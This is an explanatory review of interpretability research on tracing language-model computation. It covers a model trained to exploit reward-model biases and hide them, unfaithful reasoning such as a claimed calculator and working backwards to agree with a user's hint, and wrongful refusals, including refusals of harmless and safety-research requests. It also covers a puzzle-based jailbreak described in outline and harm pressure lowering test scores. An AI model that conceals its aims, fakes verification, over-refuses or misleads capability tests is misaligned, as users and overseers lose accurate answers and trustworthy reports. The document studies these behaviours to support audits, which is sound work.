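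The team was most surprised to find that the reward-model features were active in every conversation. Showing this took little tracing, because measuring the features' activity on the 100 prompts was enough. The team then used the graphs to identify the source of the activity and its effects. They suggest that looking for features and circuits bound to the conversation format could be a promising way to audit a model's most ingrained characteristics. An auditor could start without knowing the model's goal, by listing the features that are active in almost all conversations and rarely anywhere else. A longer list would be less useful, because the auditor would have to pick out the suspicious feature from others that would presumably also be there, such as those for politeness or for being an AI.

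Lindsey and colleagues "caution against exaggerating" how ready their methods are for audits in general. They say they may "get lucky" and catch some problems, but that there is a very significant chance of missing the computation that matters for safety. If tracing found nothing wrong with a model, they would treat that as only very modest evidence that the model was safe. They believe their case studies as a whole revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. They had not registered their hypotheses in advance or run a blinded comparison.

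One commenter in an online discussion of the paper looked forward to seeing circuit tracing tried on hard auditing games, where there is some outside check on the answer. This seems to be the right test for a claim about discovery. For this test, a hard game would need a model whose goal no training document describes, and the investigators would have to decide for themselves which replies to trace. They could still fail for a reason unrelated to the graphs if the transcoder had no feature for the goal, so the organisers would need to check for one afterwards.

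### Concealment and the later Llama studies

All three graphs show how the model exploits biases, but none shows how it hides them. To study the hiding, an investigator would have to ask the model about its motives and trace how it produces the denial.

*43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession* later used a sparse autoencoder on the Llama version of the model to compare feature activity in answers that hid the objective with activity in answers that admitted it. After a statistical correction for testing many features at once, 43 features differed. The result held in independently released datasets, but only when the analysis covered the assistant's responses alone. Averaging over whole conversations hid the difference.

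Some of these features may respond only to wording. Evasive answers tend to contain stock phrases, and a model that has never hidden anything will also have features that respond to them. A comparison with the original Llama model partly supports this explanation. Some of the 43 features tracked language patterns that the original model already had and the training strengthened, while others appeared only after the training.

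*When Are Concealment Features Learned?* tracks four of the features through the three stages of training, using the versions of the model that Sheshadri and colleagues released from each stage. One of the four is absent from the original model. Two respond to common ways of deflecting a question, such as thanking the user for it or giving a standard self-description. The fourth differs between concealing and confessing answers in both the original and trained models, but in opposite directions. The study measures the features by running each answer through the model without the question that led to it. It can therefore show when a feature begins to distinguish the two kinds of answer, but not whether the feature caused the model to write either kind.

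The same uncertainty applies to the feature that Sheshadri and colleagues found active wherever the Llama model exploited a bias. They took it as a sign of a common mechanism behind behaviours as different as quoting a country's population and urging people to vote. That would match the Haiku graphs, but interventions on Haiku also showed that the reward-model features influenced what the model wrote next. A comparable test on Llama would suppress the feature just before a biased passage and check whether the passage still appears. Outside researchers could also use the released training stages to find out when a link between the conversation format and reward-model biases first forms, if Llama has one.

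## Comparing stated reasoning with traced computation

A model can misdescribe its own computation even when nobody has trained it to conceal anything. When a user asks a language model to show its working, it writes intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Auditors can read these steps for signs of a shortcut or a bad motive, but the steps are good evidence only if they describe how the model got its answer. Researchers call written reasoning that doesn't do this unfaithful.

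Lindsey and colleagues traced the ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation on three arithmetic problems where it had written out its steps. In one, the written steps matched the computation. In another, the model reported a calculation, but the graph showed no sign of it. In the third, the model worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested.

### A square root and a cosine

The matching case required the square root of 0.64, which is 0.8. In the graph, the answer came from features for taking the square root of 64, so the operation stated in the text matched the one inside the model. To test this, the team changed the user's suggested answer in the prompt. The model still computed the root of 64 as 8 every time and reached the correct result, although it sometimes second-guessed itself. This is a narrow kind of faithfulness, because the graph supports the claim that the model took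 a square root, but a model that had memorised √64 = 8 could have written the same step.

The second problem was floor(5 × cos(23423)), where "floor" means rounding down to the nearest whole number. Claude 3.5 Haiku can't directly compute the cosine of such a large number. The essay *Tracing Thought in Language Models* reports that the model wrote "Using a calculator", gave the cosine as −0.8939 and multiplied it by 5 to get −4.4695. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so the model's answer had the wrong sign as well as the wrong size.

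Lindsey and colleagues found no evidence of a real calculation in this graph and concluded that the model was probably guessing. They call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for whether it is true. They also acknowledge that the model might have done some computation that their method missed, such as favouring certain digits because cosines tend to be close to 1 or −1. The cosine of a random angle is above 0.8 or below −0.8 about 41% of the time, so −0.8939 is a sensible guess even without any information about the particular angle.

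The team describes no intervention for this case, and it is hard to see what one would be, since there are no calculation features to suppress. Evidence from outside the graph is better. The model had no calculator, so that part of its account was false whatever the graph contained. Someone without access to the model's internals could also ask it for the cosines of many large numbers and compare the replies with the correct values. Tracing adds little here beyond support for what these checks would find. It also doesn't support the essay's stronger claim that the model chose its final answer first and then wrote steps to reach it. Lindsey and colleagues found that order only when the user supplied an answer.

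### Working backwards from the user's answer

In the third case, the user gave the same cosine problem, said they had got 4 by hand, and asked the model to double-check. A real check would find the cosine first and then compare the result with 4. The model instead wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5, and so appeared to confirm the user's answer.

The graph explains where the 8 in "0.8" came from. Features for "4" were active because of the user's suggestion. Features for "5" drew on the problem itself and on the model's own words about multiplying by 5. Together with features for dividing by 5, these activated features for "4 / 5 → 0.8", which in turn activated features for saying "8". In effect, the model solved

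5 × x = 4, so x = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

and then presented x as the cosine. The calculation reverses the multiplication but ignores the rounding down. Any cosine from 0.8 up to just below 1 would have led to the answer 4, and the model wrote the one value that needs no rounding.

The graph favours the explanation that the model got 0.8 from the user's 4, without using the angle. A reader checking the response with a calculator could easily have concluded instead that the model calculated the cosine correctly but rounded it too early, since the true value, 0.755, rounds to 0.8. Early rounding would also fully account for the wrong final answer, because 5 × 0.755 is about 3.78, which rounds down to the correct answer of 3, while 5 × 0.8 is 4.

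Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing "say 8" or "4 / 5 → 0.8" made responses beginning with "8" less likely. Suppressing "4", "5" or "divide by 5" also moved the response away from 0.8. The results for "4" and "5" are more informative than the result for "say 8", because features that directly promote a digit should matter regardless of how the model arrived at it. But suppression could still disrupt arithmetic in general. A more specific test would be to replace the "4" features with "3" features and check whether the model writes 0.6, just as replacing Texas with California produced "Sacramento". The team made the equivalent change in the prompt.

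### Changing the hint

When Lindsey and colleagues varied the user's suggested answer to the cosine problem, the model consistently produced reasoning that ended at the new suggestion. This behavioural test needs no graph, and it gives much stronger evidence that the hint influences the answer than a single response that agrees with the user. A model that ignored the hint and guessed as if it had picked an angle at random could match one suggestion by chance, but it would be unlikely to match each new one.

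| Suggested answer | Cosine obtained by working backwards | Cosines that would give this answer | Chance of agreeing by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 to just below 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 to just below 0.8 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 to just below 0.6 | 7% |

A guesser would agree with a suggestion of 4 about one time in five, but would agree with all three suggestions only about once in 730 attempts. Premature rounding can't explain agreement with all three either, because the cosine doesn't change when the user suggests a different answer. An investigator could learn more from the intermediate values. If they were 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the obvious explanation would be that the model divided each suggestion by 5, and the investigator would have inferred most of the mechanism from text alone.

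Researchers were already using hints to test whether models report what influenced them. In one study, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, two models trained to reason at length, hints about the answers to test questions, some correct and some deliberately wrong. It then checked whether a model that used a hint acknowledged it in its reasoning. This design can measure how often a model omits an influence, which three traced responses can't.

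A behavioural test can be extended to find where in the reasoning a hint had its effect, which comparing final answers with and without the hint doesn't show. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* reports experiments in which R1-Qwen-14B, a smaller reasoning model, answered multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor preferred that option. The researchers selected responses that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each response off at successive sentences, pasted the opening part under the same question without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times from each point.

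If the model picks the wrong answer in 10% of runs on its own, but in 30% when it starts from the first eight sentences of a hinted response, those sentences account for 20 percentage points of the hint's influence. Across 30 problems, the influence generally built up as the researchers pasted in more sentences. On the cosine problem, it would presumably jump once the response stated the cosine's value, because a response cut off before that point could still reach any answer, while one cut off after "0.8" would nearly always reach 4.

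In this example, an investigator who already suspected the hint could have shown without a graph that it mattered, where it entered, and probably what arithmetic connected it to the result. The graph identified the features that carried the hint's influence in the response under study. Behavioural tests can only compare that response with others, and changing the prompt may change how the model approaches the problem.

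A graph can also point to a cause that the investigator hadn't thought to test, as in the train example. The cosine prompt contained an obvious candidate cause, but a long prompt might contain dozens of numbers and remarks. Text-level methods can search these by removing each in turn, but this takes many runs when the text is long, and it may miss an influence that either of two passages is enough to produce.

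Neither approach explains why the model used the hint when the user had asked for a check. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for sycophancy or for using hints might be involved, but the graph can't confirm this because it doesn't show why attention brought the user's 4 into the calculation. A developer who wanted to stop the behaviour would need to know the reason, because a model that defers to users needs different training from one that uses any nearby number when it can't do the sum.

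### A mismatch with no hint to remove

Tracing can reveal steps that a model leaves out when it explains its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the graph estimates the sum, another works out its last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of adding the digits in columns and carrying the 1.

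This case has no hint to delete, and both methods give 95. Behavioural tests could offer clues, for instance if the model's errors on harder sums usually had the right last digit but the wrong size. But someone would first have to think of the two-path explanation, whereas the graph shows it directly.

The mismatch in the arithmetic explanation is also harmless and need not be a sign of dishonesty. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people but had to learn to do arithmetic in its own way, so it may just be giving the standard human explanation. By contrast, the false check of the cosine is a problem because the user relied on it as independent confirmation. An auditor who finds a mismatch still has to ask what the false account would lead someone to believe.

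### From short sums to reasoning models

The three traced responses are a proof of concept. They come from short prompts that Lindsey and colleagues call somewhat artificial, and the team had a clear guess about what each graph would contain. It is therefore uncertain how often Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards in ordinary use, or whether an investigator without a guess would have noticed it. The model dates from October 2024 and, as *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* points out, its developers had not trained it to generate chains of thought. Models with that training can write thousands of words before they answer. Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, and that its method would have to improve before it could handle reasoning of that length.

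A hint is also harder to trace when its influence is spread out. In the cosine problem, the hint entered through one number, so one graph was enough to find it. The results from R1-Qwen-14B suggest that a hint can instead have many small effects, by making some facts more likely to come up and some corrections less likely. The essay's researchers suspect, but haven't systematically tested, that a typical effect might raise a word's probability from 10% to 15%. In an attribution graph, an effect that small could be one weak edge among many, which an investigator might reasonably ignore or lose when pruning. Explaining the final answer could require combining graphs from dozens of sentences.

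Some later work has moved towards this. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each reasoning step, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected words to obtain a graph for each sentence. Both use the graphs to judge reasoning automatically. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) studies four reasoning models but stays at the level of text. It removes earlier parts of the reasoning one at a time and estimates how much the probability of each later part depends on them. The scores suggest that the first and last steps have a special influence, and that models may refer back to the question in the middle and later stages. This method maps a whole chain of thought, which a single attribution graph can't do, but it only links passages and doesn't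 explain the computation inside each step.

An investigator may not need to trace the whole chain, because a model can do only so much reasoning without writing it down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to decipher. Among 21,272 responses that used clues too complex for the model to decipher without writing anything down, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

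This was a lenient standard, since a model passed if it wrote out the steps but gave a false account of where they came from. The researchers had also written prompts that pushed the models to use the clues, and the reasoning of some newer models is harder to monitor. Even so, the result helps show where tracing is most useful. A model can divide 4 by 5 while producing a single token, so the division can influence the answer without appearing in the text, and a graph for that token can reveal it. A plan that takes many steps is more likely to leave evidence in the text, where an auditor can look for it with far less effort.

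A model's written response can sometimes reveal that it used a clue it didn't mention. METR gave OpenAI's o3 only the problem and another model's written response, and asked whether the answer had come from a clue. It identified 99.3% of the responses that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. The problems may have made this easier, because a correct answer with no derivation is suspicious when the problem is far beyond the responding model's ability. Models did much worse when researchers informally asked them to find the flaw in R1-Qwen-14B's hinted reasoning. Even models that could easily answer the questions themselves often accepted the argument for the wrong option. Each step in that reasoning was plausible and the bias lay in which steps R1-Qwen-14B included, so an auditor would have to compare responses with and without the hint, or trace how the model selected each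 step.

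## Tracing refusals and the handling of harmful requests

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and often test them by sending many such requests and counting the refusals. The count doesn't show why a model refused, and it misses responses that withhold something without any stated refusal. Anthropic's researchers traced both refusals and this unstated withholding in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

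### From a specific danger to a refusal

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. It refused, since mixing the two produces a toxic gas. It will advertise either one alone. Its refusals very often begin with "I", so the team built an attribution graph for that word.

In the graph, features for the two chemicals activated features for the dangers of mixing them. These activated a group of features for harmful requests, which in turn activated features for the assistant refusing, and those raised the score of "I". Features for "Human" and "Assistant" also contributed. The assistant and refusal features had negative edges to another group of features, for warning the user. The team suspects that training pushed the model so hard towards its standard apology that it suppressed a warning the model would otherwise have given.

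To test the graph, they suppressed three groups of features in the original model.

| Features suppressed | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | Something closer to a public safety notice |
| Human and Assistant | An immediate warning instead of the usual refusal |

The warning in the first reply came late because the team had suppressed the features only on the prompt. The model could detect the danger again once it had written "bleach" and "ammonia" in its reply.

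The second result is the most useful to a developer because it separates having information about a danger from using it to refuse. If a model had complied with this request, a refusal count would not show whether it lacked the relevant chemical information or failed to connect that information to refusing, and these faults need different training. Asking the model whether the mixture is dangerous would help, but a model can answer correctly and still not use the information elsewhere. The suppressed warning would be even harder to find from the model's outputs alone, because the model normally never writes it.

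Other refusals have a different cause. When Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport an invented person plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. They used the graph to trace this reply to "can't answer" features. These are on by default in conversations, but features for familiar people switch them off. When the team artificially activated those familiarity features, the model named a sport. Both kinds of refusal begin with "I", so a crude count could treat them as the same.

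### How general the refusal circuit is

A transcoder's weights also give a rough estimate of how features interact across prompts. Lindsey and colleagues worked back from a harmful-request feature and found features for specific harms, such as assassination and blackmail, which were active mostly in ordinary documents. They then built graphs for 200 varied harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test set and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused. This is better evidence of a common mechanism than the bleach example alone, though averaging over graphs can hide requests that the model refuses through a different mechanism.

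The team hypothesizes that the model learns about separate kinds of harm from its initial training text, and that later training connects these to a general concept of a harmful request. They point out that feature dictionaries trained only on that initial kind of text contained very few refusal features. This is weak support, because a dictionary trained on text with few refusals is unlikely to learn features for them, even if the model has them.

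*SafeEvo* (2026) complicates the hypothesis. It reports refusal circuits in Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B after pretraining alone. Each circuit was a set of components with under 1% of the model's parameters, and removing the circuits left refusal rates of at most 0.63%. So some of the mechanism for refusing can exist before safety training, perhaps because internet text already includes conversations in which chatbots refuse. Later training could still strengthen this mechanism or connect it to more kinds of harm.

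Much other research on open models describes refusal as a direction in the model's activations. As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, researchers first found that removing one direction suppresses refusal and adding it causes refusal. Later studies found many directions with this effect, and a separate direction that represents whether a request is harmful. The Haiku results fit the later findings better, because the influential features fell into several loose groups and harmful-request features came before refusal features.

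Researchers can remove a refusal direction without knowing how the model produces it. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) addresses this by scoring the connections inside a model according to how much they contribute to the refusal direction at one layer. Disabling the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, out of about 261,000, reduced the refusal rate on 64 harmful prompts from 93.8% to 20.3%. Restoring only the refusal direction at that layer recovered 94.2% of the loss on a related measure, the odds of starting a refusal. This is strong causal evidence about where the refusal is computed. But unlike a graph of features, the method doesn't identify the concepts involved, so it couldn't show, for example, that a refusal depended on the dangers of mixing two chemicals.

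### A refusal that came late

Lindsey and colleagues also traced an adversarial prompt that partly worked. The prompt hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle and asked the model to solve the puzzle and explain how to make the weapon. The model wrote the name, gave a sentence of partial instructions, and then declined to go into detail.

The graph suggests that the model neither worked out the word before writing it nor was willing to help, although a reader of the reply might reasonably assume both. Separate groups of features each extracted a letter or two from the puzzle and raised the score of outputs containing them. The model never combined these letters into a representation of the weapon, so nothing could trigger a refusal before it wrote the word. It would have misspelled the ending about 10% of the time, which fits this explanation.

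Writing the word didn't produce a refusal either. Features for the weapon and for a request for instructions were both active at that point, but the model had not yet combined them. When a user asked the same question directly, features for making the weapon led the model to refuse. In the puzzle version, these features became active only after the model had restated the request in its own words.

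The team tested this by activating one of the "making" features on the word the model had just written, at ten times its later strength. The model then refused at once, with an 85% probability on "I" as the first word of the refusal. Across a wide range of strengths, features for the weapon in general never made refusal the most likely reply and raised its probability to only 6%. The comparison rules out the simpler explanation that a stronger reminder of the topic would have been enough to make the model refuse.

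The graph could not show why the harmful-request features had not activated strongly, because it leaves out inactive features. The team used the graphs of the other refusals to guide a manual search for candidate features and found two, at about 30% and 10% of their activation in the direct version.

### Why the model finished its sentence

After the model had restated the request, the "making" features reached about 80% of their usual strength, but the probability of an immediate refusal was only about 5%. One word later, the model said in about 30% of completions that it would not give specifics. But once it had started listing materials, it almost always continued to the end of the sentence or clause. Lindsey and colleagues checked the plausible alternatives at each word and found that continuing the list usually had a probability above 99%.

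These probabilities come from the model's outputs, so measuring them doesn't require a graph. They show that grammar and consistency kept the model continuing its answer, and that a full stop gave it a chance to stop. In the graph for the next word, "However", features for a new sentence combined with harmful-request features to start the refusal.

The effect of switching off the new-sentence features depended on how the team treated attention. When they held attention fixed, the probability of "However" fell from 59% to 7%, but the model still refused, now usually starting with "I". When they let the model recompute its attention, it carried on with the instructions. An auditor who ran only the first test would have concluded that the features affect the wording of the refusal, but the second test shows that they affect whether the model refuses, through a change in attention that the graph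 leaves out.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a study of a defence for open models, offers a possible parallel. It tracked transcoder features linked to refusal while a model continued a harmful reply. These features were almost inactive until the researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The features then became active again, and the model refused. In both cases, a model that had started on harmful text refused when it reached a natural starting point. The mechanisms may differ, because in Haiku the harmful-request features were already active before the sentence ended.

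### A refusal with an unexpected cause

The clearest example of tracing leading to a discovery began as a routine comparison. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, examined a second disguised version of the weapon request, in which the word was easier to recover. The model refused it. They expected the model to be slightly closer to complying than when asked directly, but not as close as it was with the puzzle.

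The graph for the refusal had no features specific to making the weapon. Features for the weapon fed directly into the harmful-request features, and the verb "make" had very little influence. If the graph was right, the model should still refuse when "make" was changed to "detect". Chen and Lindsey made this change, and the model refused the now harmless request, wrongly implying that the user wanted to create a weapon. It answered the same harmless question when the word was hidden in the original puzzle. Further tests using only prompts and replies confirmed that the second disguise made the model more likely to refuse than an ordinary question did.

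A refusal count would have recorded the original reply as a success. Testing harmless variants takes little effort and would have exposed the fault, but the researchers had no reason to test this one until they traced the model's computation. The behavioural tests that followed provided most of the evidence.

Chen and Lindsey also built a graph for the word "creating" in the mistaken refusal. It suggested that the refusal, once begun, had to name something harmful, so the model filled in a likely activity involving the weapon. When they suppressed the refusal features, the model instead named weapon detection, which was what the user had asked about.

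This reading depended on labeling the features carefully. In the public examples, a few features looked specific to making the weapon, which would have supported the opposite conclusion. On more varied text, one of these features also responded to usernames, computer code and an emoji. An outside reader with only the public examples could easily have misread the graph.

The graph didn't show the root cause, because the paths into the harmful-request features mostly led back to error nodes. Chen and Lindsey speculate that the disguise resembled adversarial prompts the model had learned to refuse in training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) proposes a similar cause for wrongful refusals in general. Models learn to associate refusal with harmless wording that happened to appear in harmful training examples. The harmless questions they reject have activations closer to those of that wording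 than the harmless questions they accept do. Comparing activations can cover many questions at once, but closeness alone doesn't show that the wording caused a particular refusal.

Wrongful refusals, such as Claude Opus 4.6's refusals of safety research, are a practical problem, but removing them doesn't guarantee a good answer. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people who disclosed suicidal thoughts, where refusing to engage can itself be unsafe. They derived a refusal direction from harmful requests unrelated to self-harm. On a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many refusals, removing this direction from Llama-3.1-8B reduced refusals from 34.0% to 0.3%, but the share of replies in which an AI judge found at least one risk rose from 48.2% to 71.9%. When the model instead received labels for the posts' themes and instructions developed with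 clinicians, refusals fell to 0.5% and risky replies to 2.8%.

The same team built attribution graphs for 20 inattentive replies from three smaller open models. The graphs suggest that a model can represent the risk of suicide while other features steer the reply towards hedging or a stock apology. The team calls this analysis exploratory, and its evidence is much weaker than the evidence from removing the direction, which the team did in different models. Few published graphs show how open models handle harmful topics. One example is an automated analysis of harmful advice from Llama 3.1 8B.

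### Tracing through attention

Attribution graphs that held attention fixed could not fully explain the late refusal or the multiple-choice question about the Second World War. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., July 2025) introduced a way to explain the attention itself.

Each attention layer contains many attention heads. At the current position, a head forms a query, which is roughly what it is looking for. At each earlier position it forms a key, which is roughly what that position offers. The better the query and key match, the higher the attention score and the more information the head brings forward from there. Both depend on the features active at their positions, so the score breaks down into contributions from pairs of features:

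c(i, j) = a(i) × a(j) × w(i, j)

Here a(i) is the activation of a feature on the query side, a(j) is the activation of a feature on the key side, and w(i, j) is how strongly the head's weights match the two. A negative weight means the pair makes the head attend less to that position. The score is the sum over all pairs, plus terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture.

The method also calculates how much each attention head contributed to each edge in the graph. A standard graph sums these contributions, which can hide the important step. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow and, in another version, whether it is red. Fairly similar features on "banana" fed the "plausible" response in the first case and the "mismatch" response in the second. The main difference was which heads carried the information.

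For the question about the war, the heads attended to option B because a "correct answer" feature on "1945" matched a query for a multiple-choice answer. The team weakened that feature on option B and added it to other options to check this. They could not fully trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs.

To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders, so effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study. Their method also explains the score at each position separately, but a head's attention depends on how the scores compare. Investigators therefore still have to search by hand for the feature pairs that turned attention away from a position.

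Some standard graphs still hold attention fixed, including those built with the open-source software used in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which takes a couple of minutes at most to build a graph. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) say that researchers still lack tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token, and propose another way to break down queries and keys.

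### Wrong answers under harm pressure

Anthropic's researchers soon applied this method to a way of withholding information that counting refusals would miss. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, an effect they call harm pressure. The model still chose an option when it answered wrongly, so its reply didn't look like a refusal.

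Comparing the two versions shows that the statement caused the errors, but at least three explanations fit. The statement might have changed which answer the model represented as correct. The model might have selected the right answer and then switched to the other at a late stage. Or something might have stopped it from retrieving the right answer.

Goel and colleagues tested the first explanation by measuring the "correct answer" feature on both options. The feature was weaker overall than without the statement, but it was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, so the model usually still represented the right answer. This test was a feature search and needed no tracing.

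Under harm pressure, the heads that select an answer gave the two options similar attention, often with slightly more on the wrong one. This doesn't match the second explanation, which predicts that these heads would still attend mainly to the right option and that the switch would come later.

The remaining possibility was interference with attention. On the query side, the team found a "refuse and redirect" feature, which is normally active when the model declines a harmful request and offers something else. This feature had a strong negative interaction with key-side features that detect harm, 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. Its interaction with the "correct answer" feature was negligible. The model was therefore attending less to content it had marked as harmful, which reduced its attention to the right answer.

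An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose one head's score for each option comes from two pairs of features:

| Pair of features | Right option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| "Need an answer" and "correct answer" | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| "Refuse and redirect" and "harm detection" | −2.4 | −0.2 |
| Total score | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If the head divides its attention between only these two places, the right option gets 45%. Without the second pair, it would get 88%. The "correct answer" feature is equally active in both cases, so you couldn't tell why the answer changed by looking at that feature alone.

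Goel and colleagues then suppressed the "refuse and redirect" feature, and accuracy rose to 93%. They got the same result when they suppressed it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads, which makes it much less likely that the feature acted through another route. A standard graph holds attention fixed, so it could not have connected this feature to the wrong answer through those queries.

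The account is incomplete. Suppressing "harm detection" on the right option did not consistently restore the right answer in the real model, though it should work just as well in the invented example. Increasing harm detection on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The team suggests that the model may detect harm through many features across several layers, so suppressing a few of them isn't enough. Parts of the activations that their features did not capture also interacted with "refuse and redirect".

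Researchers also disagree about how models answer multiple-choice questions. *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that a feature marking the correct option cannot be the only mechanism, because models seem to use a similar mechanism even where such a feature couldn't work. However, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) finds that the line breaks between options carry strong signals of whether an option is correct, which supports part of the "correct answer" account. These findings bear on whether the "correct answer" feature is a good measure of what the model knows, but they don't change the effect of suppressing "refuse and redirect".

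The evidence does not establish that this behaviour is deliberate deception. A model that reliably identified the right answer and chose the other would score close to zero. The score of 48.1% is what guessing would produce, and it fits two competing influences on attention better than a consistent plan to mislead. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the findings like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

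### Consequences for capability tests

Developers and outside evaluators test whether models have dangerous knowledge, partly to decide what safeguards the models need. Harm pressure could make these tests misleading. On two-option questions, evaluators can correct for guessing by doubling the accuracy and subtracting 100%. Haiku answered every question correctly when the harmful statement was absent, but under harm pressure its corrected score was about −4%, which would normally mean that it knew none of the answers.

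The simplest check is to ask the same questions in neutral wording, which requires no access to the model's internals. This works less well when the subject itself signals harm, because there may be no neutral version. Evaluators with more access could test the base model, the version before it was trained to act as an assistant. Harm pressure did not affect Haiku's base model, which scored 100%. But a base model may lack abilities that the finished model gained later, so testing it cannot replace testing the finished model.

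Evaluators can also use tracing to check a score. If suppressing a known refusal feature raises the score, the original score understated what the model could do. This check would be most useful on difficult questions, where evaluators don't already know that the model has the answer. If the score stays the same, the model may lack the knowledge, or a mechanism that nobody has found may be blocking the answer. Goel and colleagues found signs of similar interactions when users described medical symptoms or asked for help with fraud, but they have not shown how common the effect is in other models or in longer answers.

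## Detecting faulty or unfaithful reasoning from graphs at scale

An investigator who reads attribution graphs one at a time can't check thousands of reasoning steps. Some research teams have instead used software to summarise each graph and trained classifiers to recognise bad reasoning from the summaries. On small open models, these classifiers found wrong steps and wrong answers better than the methods in the same studies that needed less computation. The evidence that they can find unfaithful reasoning is much weaker, mainly because the labels come from people who read only the text.

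### Wrong steps and unfaithful steps

A reasoning step is wrong if it contains a mistake, and unfaithful if it misdescribes the computation behind it. After adding 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1, which is a correct method but not the one it had used. A model that multiplies when it should add, and writes that it is multiplying, makes a mistake but reports it accurately.

Anyone who knows the right answer can mark a reasoning step as wrong, but marking it as unfaithful requires knowing what the model computed, which ordinary reasoning datasets don't include.

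Text-level methods such as *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* measure whether later text depends on a step, but that dependence isn't enough to show that the reasoning is faithful either. In the cosine problem, changing or deleting the written 0.8 would have shown that later text depended on it, but the response was still unfaithful.

### Turning a graph into numbers

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao and colleagues at Meta looked for wrong steps. They call their method Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). They trained a transcoder for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had the model solve problems in writing, and built a graph at the last token of each step. After pruning each graph, they calculated three groups of statistics:

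- **Overall measures:** the number of features left in the graph, the probability of the most likely next token, and how evenly the model spread its probability over the alternatives.
- **Node measures:** how active and influential the features were, how much influence came from error nodes, and how many features each layer contributed.
- **Shape:** how densely the edges connected the nodes, whether a few nodes acted as hubs, and how short the path was from a prompt token to an output.

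A gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, then learned to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong. Its inputs did not include the features' meanings, so two graphs about different concepts would get the same score if their statistics matched.

The token at which the graph is built also matters. A graph built at the end of "7 * 14 = 98" explains what the model writes after 98, so it includes features from the calculation only if they also influence that next token. When the graph was built instead at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step under test, the score fell on arithmetic but barely changed on word problems. The classifier may therefore be partly detecting that the model has reached a hard point in the problem. Sampling the same step many times and comparing the correct versions with the wrong ones would help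 separate difficulty from faulty computation.

### How well CRV found wrong steps

The team used two artificial datasets, one of true-or-false expressions and one of arithmetic problems, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For the artificial problems, they kept a step only if a larger Llama model and an automatic check agreed on whether it was correct. For GSM8K, they used only the larger model's labels, which they partly reviewed by hand. They discarded everything after the first mistake in each response because a correct sum that uses a wrong number from an earlier step is hard to classify.

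The scores below give the percentage chance that a method ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50.

| Dataset | Wrong steps | CRV | Best output-based method | Best activation-based method | CRV's margin over the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false | 0.2% | 75.9 | 58.8 | 53.6 | 17.1 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.5 | 76.5 | 69.4 | 16.0 |
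| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.2 | 62.6 | 56.5 | 7.6 |

These margins are large and don't depend on one kind of classifier. A simple logistic regression on the same graph statistics scored 73.8 on GSM8K, higher than the classifier in the table.

However, the competing methods may have been weak. The best ones used the model's output scores and no labelled examples, whereas CRV learned from labelled steps. The team also trained two classifiers directly on the model's activations, but these scored only between 53 and 56. On two of the three datasets, the search for the best layer selected layer 0 for both classifiers. That layer contains only the token embeddings, before the model has processed the text. A stronger activation-based classifier might have narrowed the gap.

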